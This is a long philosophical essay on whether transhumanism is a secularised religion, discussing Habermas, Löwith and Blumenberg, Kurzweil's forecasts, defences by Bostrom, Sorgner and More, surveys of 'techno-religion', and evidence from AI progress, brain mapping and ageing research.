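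The speech also discusses the word "secularisation", which originally referred to the state's seizure of church property. Habermas says that people have drawn two opposite stories from it, one in which reason replaces religion with something better and another in which modern ideas are stolen from religion. He rejects both because they assume that either religion or science can gain only at the other's expense. He proposes instead that secular people can try to translate what a religious idea still expresses into their own language, as he does with creatureliness. He later wrote a two-volume history of philosophy about faith and knowledge, which is 1,752 pages long according to *Habermas, Historian* (Specter, 2022).

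Critical theory is full of religious ideas in secular form, as Habermas points out. Adorno wrote that knowledge has no light except the light that redemption sheds on the world, and Horkheimer said that critical theory knows there is no God and believes in him all the same. A critic from this tradition can hardly object to transhumanism just because it has inherited a religious hope, but he can ask what has become of that hope. Habermas says that the lost belief in resurrection has left a void, and he is thinking of people who were humiliated and murdered and to whom nobody can now make amends. Longevity escape velocity would not help them, because it would help only those still alive when it arrives.

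### Löwith, Blumenberg and the year 2045

The phrase "secular salvation" relies on the older idea that modern belief in progress is Christian hope in worldly form. The best-known defender of this idea is Karl Löwith, a pupil of Heidegger whom the Nazis drove into exile, and its best-known opponent is Hans Blumenberg. Both are background to the comparison between transhumanism and religion, but Assheuer may not have had either in mind. His 2025 essay bases its genealogy on Ernst Jünger.

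In *Meaning in History* (1949), Löwith works backwards from the nineteenth century to the Bible. He argues that Greek historians saw human affairs as a repeating rise and fall, like growth and decay in nature. Jews and Christians expected history to lead to a fulfilment that would give meaning to everything before it. Enlightenment thinkers such as Condorcet replaced God's providence with human progress but kept the belief that history moves towards a goal. Löwith finds the same pattern in Marx, whose working class suffers, wins a last battle and brings in a realm of freedom.

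One of Löwith's examples is especially close to Kurzweil's view of history. The twelfth-century abbot Joachim of Fiore divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. He counted forty-two generations of thirty years from the birth of Christ, and his followers expected the new age in 1260. Kurzweil divides history into six epochs, counts doublings of computing power and expects the singularity in 2045. In both schemes the date is calculated from a regular interval and is near enough that many people alive at the time can hope to see it.

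In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), Blumenberg denies that progress is a copy of this Christian hope. Christians expected God to break into history from outside and end it, whereas believers in progress extend what is already happening into the future. Blumenberg traces the idea of progress to separate experiences, including astronomy, where each generation improved on the last one's observations, and the quarrel over whether modern writers could equal the ancients. He adds that Christians often feared the end of the world and prayed for its delay, so their expectation of it is an unlikely source of optimism.

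By this account, Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 assumes only ordinary progress. He extends a curve of falling prices, which engineers brought about, and his forecast fails if the curve flattens. Even the word "singularity" fits his idea less well than Vernor Vinge's, because Vinge describes a sudden break with everything people can predict, which is closer to the religious idea of a last day.

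Yet Blumenberg also explains how a modest idea of progress grew into a theory of history as a whole. Christianity had taught people to ask what history is for, and they kept asking after they had stopped accepting the Christian answer. Theories of progress then had to supply a new one, a process Blumenberg calls "reoccupation". Something similar happens in Kurzweil's books. His sixth epoch, in which intelligence spreads through all matter, gives the universe a purpose that cannot be derived from the price of computing. His date of 2045 also depends on a threshold he chose and does not follow from the price curve alone.

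Even if Löwith's genealogy is right, it does not make the forecast false, because an idea with religious origins can still be true. Blumenberg also asks for stricter proof of those origins. Anyone who claims that modern thinkers took an idea from Christianity must identify the idea, show that it was originally Christian, and show that they took it. This is easy with Peter Thiel, who talks about the Antichrist. Kurzweil's wish to escape death is weak evidence, since the hero of the Babylonian *Epic of Gilgamesh* already seeks eternal life. His six epochs are better evidence, because they form a single history that leads the whole world towards fulfilment, an idea Löwith found in Augustine but not in Herodotus or Thucydides.

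## Replies to the critique and the points in dispute

Most transhumanist philosophers deny that they see history as leading the whole world towards fulfilment. They say that they want to improve human life step by step, using methods anyone can check, and that critics mistake the boldest forecasts for the whole movement. Krüger gives them some support, recalling that nobody he talked to at a transhumanist congress in London in 2000 had heard of Kurzweil, who became the centre of attention only after his 2005 book.

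### The case for longer lives

In *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, Bostrom (2005) argues for life extension with a fairy tale. A dragon demands ten thousand people every day, and over the centuries people come to accept this. Spiritual men promise a life after death without dragons, others say the dragon has its place in the natural order, and the king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time. Finally, scientists design a missile that pierces the dragon's scales and kills it. The dragon stands for ageing, and Bostrom concludes that people have "compelling moral reasons to get rid of human senescence", the body's decline with age. He wants to add years of good health, and says that extra years of sickness would be pointless.

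A critic can reply that the dragon in Bostrom's fable is an intruder, whereas people build their careers, families and sense of time around growing old. Bostrom partly anticipates this, because his characters have also organised their society around the dragon and mistake the habit for wisdom. His argument is hard to resist for anyone who approves of treating a heart attack at eighty and objects only to slowing the ageing that made it likely.

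Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a German philosopher who teaches in Rome, links transhumanism directly to ordinary medicine. In an essay for zur debatte (2023), the magazine of the Catholic academy in Munich, he groups vaccines, antibiotics and anaesthetics, all products of the last 250 years, with gene editing and brain implants. He writes that most people share an interest in living longer in good health. He finds mind uploading highly implausible, and he calls it a caricature to describe transhumanists as people who want to become immortal on a hard disk.

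The philosopher John Danaher (*In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, 2023) agrees with Sorgner that no serious transhumanist should speak of immortality, and he warns against "epistemically unwarranted leaps of faith" about where technology is going. But he also says that transhumanist circles endorse Silicon Valley fantasies "too commonly". The modest position is therefore well documented among philosophers, but it is less clear how many other transhumanists hold it.

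Max More, who gave the word "transhumanism" its modern sense in 1990, is harder to place. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he rejects perfection and utopia as goals and speaks of perpetual progress, yet he also writes that posthumans would no longer suffer from "disease, aging and inevitable death". The word "inevitable" may be important here. Metanexus' *H+: Transhumanism*, a reply to another critic, explains that someone who had lived ten billion years could still die in the next hour, so nobody could ever know that she was immortal. That is a fair correction of the word "immortal", but a hope for ten billion years is still very different from Sorgner's hope.

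More also describes transhumanists as rationalists who are ready to revise their beliefs, but he says that no specific predictions are essential to transhumanism. Their readiness to revise means less if a failed prediction wouldn't require them to revise anything essential. If no machine has passed the Turing test by the end of 2029, Kurzweil will have been wrong, but More will have no prediction to revise, because he has committed himself only to a general direction. Kurzweil's claims are therefore easier to test than More's, although critics more often compare Kurzweil to a prophet.

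### Progress and democracy

These defences do not answer Assheuer's main complaint, that people who treat technology as a gift of evolution need not justify it to anyone. More, however, believes that progress is possible and desirable but expressly denies that it is inevitable. The principles he wrote for his movement include an "open society" with free criticism, the rule of law and dispersed power. Assheuer's objection to Jünger does not apply to a transhumanist who accepts all this.

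Sorgner claims that no leading transhumanist supports an authoritarian order. He points out that Habermas attacks the movement as a threat to pluralism, while the Russian nationalist Alexander Dugin calls it an idea of the devil because it is pluralist. Sorgner thinks Dugin describes the movement more accurately but judges it wrongly. Sorgner himself wants the state to collect people's digital data, anonymize it, sell it and spend the profits on public health insurance, which puts his politics far from those of the investors Assheuer describes.

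Whether Sorgner is right about the leaders depends on who counts as a leader. Peter Thiel has put money into research on ageing, and he wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Sorgner can leave him out as an investor rather than a thinker, but Assheuer is writing about people with power, and Thiel has more than any philosopher in the movement. Max More himself concedes that transhumanists who stress going beyond the human and neglect the humanist half of the word "transhumanism" might come to reject the open society. Assheuer means much the same when he accuses the cyberlibertarians of halving modernity.

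Sorgner's reply is a more serious challenge to Assheuer's 1999 article. He regards Sloterdijk as a bioconservative, someone who wants to protect human nature from technical change, rather than a transhumanist. If he is right, Assheuer's first attack had the wrong target. The objection to breeding by an elite would still hold, but it would hardly apply to transhumanists who leave the choice to individuals.

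### Is it a religion?

According to Sorgner, Habermas compared transhumanists to a sect in 2014. Sorgner replies that they have no rites, saviours, prayers, saints, commandments or even compulsory dogmas, and that they must change their plans in response to new scientific results. If a religion requires such practices and fixed beliefs, transhumanism is not a religion.

Michael Latzer, who studies media change at the University of Zurich, uses a different standard in *Wie die Techno-Religion unsere Welt verzaubert* (2026) and reaches the opposite conclusion. He describes an "implicit" religion, which has no church or community and which believers may not recognise as a religion. He looks at what it does for believers, which is to give them orientation and meaning and to promise them qualities that people once ascribed to gods: omniscience through generative AI, omnipresence through the settlement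 of space, omnipotence through artificial life and immortality through uploading.

Latzer supports this with figures for Switzerland. Almost half the population believes in a future superintelligence that will surpass people in nearly every field, and most of these believers expect it within five years. Just under a quarter suspect some higher authority behind the suggestions of digital services, and 15 per cent say they find spiritual peace through such services. The first figure is poor evidence of religion, because someone can expect superintelligence after reading about benchmark results. Belief in a higher authority behind digital suggestions sounds much more like faith, but a person can hold it without wanting to enhance or upload herself.

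Peter Kirchschlaeger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, rejects the term "techno-religion" for the supposed omniscience of a superintelligence. The university's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026) summarizes his contribution to an article in the Zurich daily *Tages-Anzeiger* of 24 December 2025. He argues that so-called AI lacks essential elements of a religion, above all the possibility of a personal relationship with the divine. This criterion fits Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but it would exclude schools of Buddhism that have no personal god. It also does little to weaken Assheuer's critique, because someone can believe in a doctrine of salvation without having a personal relationship with a god.

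More takes a position between Latzer and Sorgner. He says transhumanism can fulfil some of the functions of a religion without faith or a higher power. He also cites a 2005 pilot study in which strongly religious people tended to see transhumanism as a competitor, as one would expect if both meet the same need. In Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*, More recalls suggesting that transhumanists replace the Christian calendar with one that starts in 1620, the year Francis Bacon published *Novum Organum*.

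Krüger prefers to drop the question because the movement includes both Christians and fierce critics of religion. He asks instead what its members do with religious ideas. As part of his answer, he corrects the dispute between Löwith and Blumenberg, who both relied mainly on continental thinkers hostile to the churches. Krüger argues that the ideas of progress and providence seldom separated in Britain and America. The chemist and theologian Joseph Priestley saw scientific progress as part of God's programme, and the American minister Josiah Strong wrote in 1893 that "the truths of science are God's truths". Many American Protestants believed that human effort would help to bring about Christ's thousand-year reign on earth.

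This background makes Kurzweil's mixture of engineering and cosmic purpose look much less odd. Krüger also finds a closer model in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who taught that evolution leads the universe towards a divine "Omega Point". The physicist Frank Tipler turned this into a theory of computation at the end of time. In Krüger's reading, Kurzweil adopts the structure of both theories without their vocabulary. This partly meets Blumenberg's demand for proof, because Krüger identifies the idea, its Christian author and a route by which it could have reached Kurzweil.

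### What a likeness to religion can show

The religious origins of transhumanist ideas do not settle whether Kurzweil's forecasts are true. Philosophers call judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. In 1931 the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom", and some physicists distrusted the idea because it reminded them of Genesis. Astronomers accepted a hot, dense beginning after 1965, when they detected the radiation it should have left behind, and that measurement did not depend on Lemaître's priesthood or the idea's resemblance to scripture.

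Some transhumanists accept the likeness to religion and see nothing wrong with it. *A False Account of Transhumanism* (2024), a reply to a critic, grants that the movement "does indeed often function as misrecognized religion" and adds that almost everyone, religious or not, hopes for a better world.

The likeness can still help a reader see where to be careful, for example in judging motives. The economist and psychotherapist Martin Schürz argues in a 2026 book that technology billionaires experience death as the last limit on the power their money gives them, and pursue immortality to master their fear of it. Christoph Deutschmann, in his November 2026 review essay *Unsterblichkeit* in Soziopolis, finds this too narrowly psychological and notes that many old people are content for life to end. Schürz himself mentions a British survey in which only a third of respondents wanted to live to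 100.

Even if Schürz is right about the billionaires, his diagnosis is only a reason to check their figures. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested one version of the suspicion by collecting 95 dated predictions of human-level AI to see whether forecasters tend to place it just within their own lifetimes. They found no evidence of this, but the forecasters did tend to place it fifteen to twenty-five years ahead, whatever year they were writing in.

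Claims about authority also need care. Krüger cites the science writer Dylan Evans's observation that the same people announce superintelligence and then warn against it, and that whole institutes depend on doing both. Krüger adds that Kurzweil recommends food supplements in his advice books, and that firms in this market profit from people's hope of living until the real therapies arrive. None of this makes Kurzweil a fraud. Outsiders can redo the calculation behind his date of 2045, which makes him a forecaster rather than a prophet.

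Krüger remarks that in the history of religion, beliefs that can't be tested empirically have often lasted longer than beliefs people could check. Kurzweil's predicted dates can be checked, and he has kept to 2029 for the Turing test since 1999. He has been less consistent about longevity escape velocity. Between 2024 and 2026 he postponed the date by two years, so it was six years away both times. One revision proves little, but if he keeps postponing the date by a year every year, it will never arrive.

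According to an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, if the dates predicted by Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey turn out to be too early, the people who benefit will be the descendants of those alive now, who will themselves have died in the ordinary way. The essay mentions that some transhumanists see cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, as a way around this. Cryonics also protects their hope from disappointment, because they cannot learn while frozen that the forecast was wrong.

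### Machine progress

The hope for rapidly improving machines has the strongest evidence behind it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, obtained access to internal data at Anthropic and estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is a partial version of the loop Vinge described, with people still involved.

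Forecasters disagree about how far the loop will go. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Even this fairly cautious estimate is five years before Kurzweil's singularity. But machines could do all human work without being connected to anyone's brain, so neither result would be much evidence for or against the merger Kurzweil expects.

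Assheuer never predicted that the machines would fail, so fast progress does not refute him. It makes his question about control more urgent. METR's assessment bears on that question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be a sensible precaution, but voters and parliaments therefore cannot see the best evidence of how fast the technology is moving.

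### Uploading

Brain mapping has advanced quickly. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 nerve cells. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 nerve cells and about 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres.

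A human brain has about 620,000 times as many nerve cells as a fly's, which is a little over nineteen doublings. If the number of mapped cells doubled every year, as Kurzweil said in 2005 that brain-scanning data did, the human map would be finished around 2043. From the worm to the fly, however, each doubling took more than four years on average, and at that pace the human map would arrive early in the next century. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and AI already does much of the tracing of cells through the images. Still, the sixty-year difference shows how much Kurzweil's timetable depends on the assumed rate.

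Uploading a mind would also take more than a map of the brain's wiring. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring into a computer model, giving every cell the same simple rule for responding to signals. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting cells, the cells that extend the fly's feeding tube also became active. The result is impressive support for the idea that wiring explains behaviour, but the model reproduced a reflex common to all fruit flies, whereas an upload would have to preserve what one individual has learned.

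Krüger thinks an exact emulation is impossible in principle, because quantum mechanics rules out a complete prediction of what the particles in a brain will do. But an emulation need not reproduce every particle, since a living person remains the same person even though the molecules in her brain constantly move at random.

Krüger's political objections are stronger. He asks who would own an uploaded person, and whether it might be the company that stores her. The company could change her opinions by slightly adjusting the software. If uploads could vote, someone could decide an election by making billions of copies in seconds. Assheuer would therefore have more reason to worry about democracy if uploading worked. If it never works, the promise of eternal life by machine fails, but Assheuer's objection to investors who want no interference from parliaments would be just as strong.

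### Lifespan

Recent data suggest that human lifespan is not approaching escape velocity. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, studied deaths between 1990 and 2019 in some of the world's longest-lived populations. Life expectancy at birth rose by about six and a half years over that period, less than three months a year, and the rise was slowing. They think it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men will reach 100, unless someone finds a way to slow ageing itself. Curing single diseases adds little to life expectancy, because old people who escape one disease soon develop another.

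Researchers have slowed ageing in mice. In 2025, a team at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing in Cologne reported that two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, together lengthened the animals' lives by about 30 per cent. Mice often respond to drugs that do nothing for people, but if the same gain carried over, someone who would have died at 80 would live to about 104.

That would fulfil the hope of Sorgner and Danaher, provided the extra years were healthy. It would not be escape velocity, because the drugs would add 24 years only once, and further treatments of the same size would each have to arrive before the years already gained ran out. Kurzweil expects AI to supply these treatments by testing drugs on simulated bodies. METR's finding supports that expectation only indirectly, since it concerns well-specified tasks, and nobody can yet specify a whole ageing body well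 enough to do without trials on real bodies.

Of these technologies, a drug against ageing would be the most practical test of Assheuer's view of politics. It would require a regulator's approval and a decision about who pays, but no divine superintelligence or theory of cosmic evolution. Bostrom could defend it as medicine, and Assheuer's argument gives no reason to forbid it as long as the public can argue about the terms.
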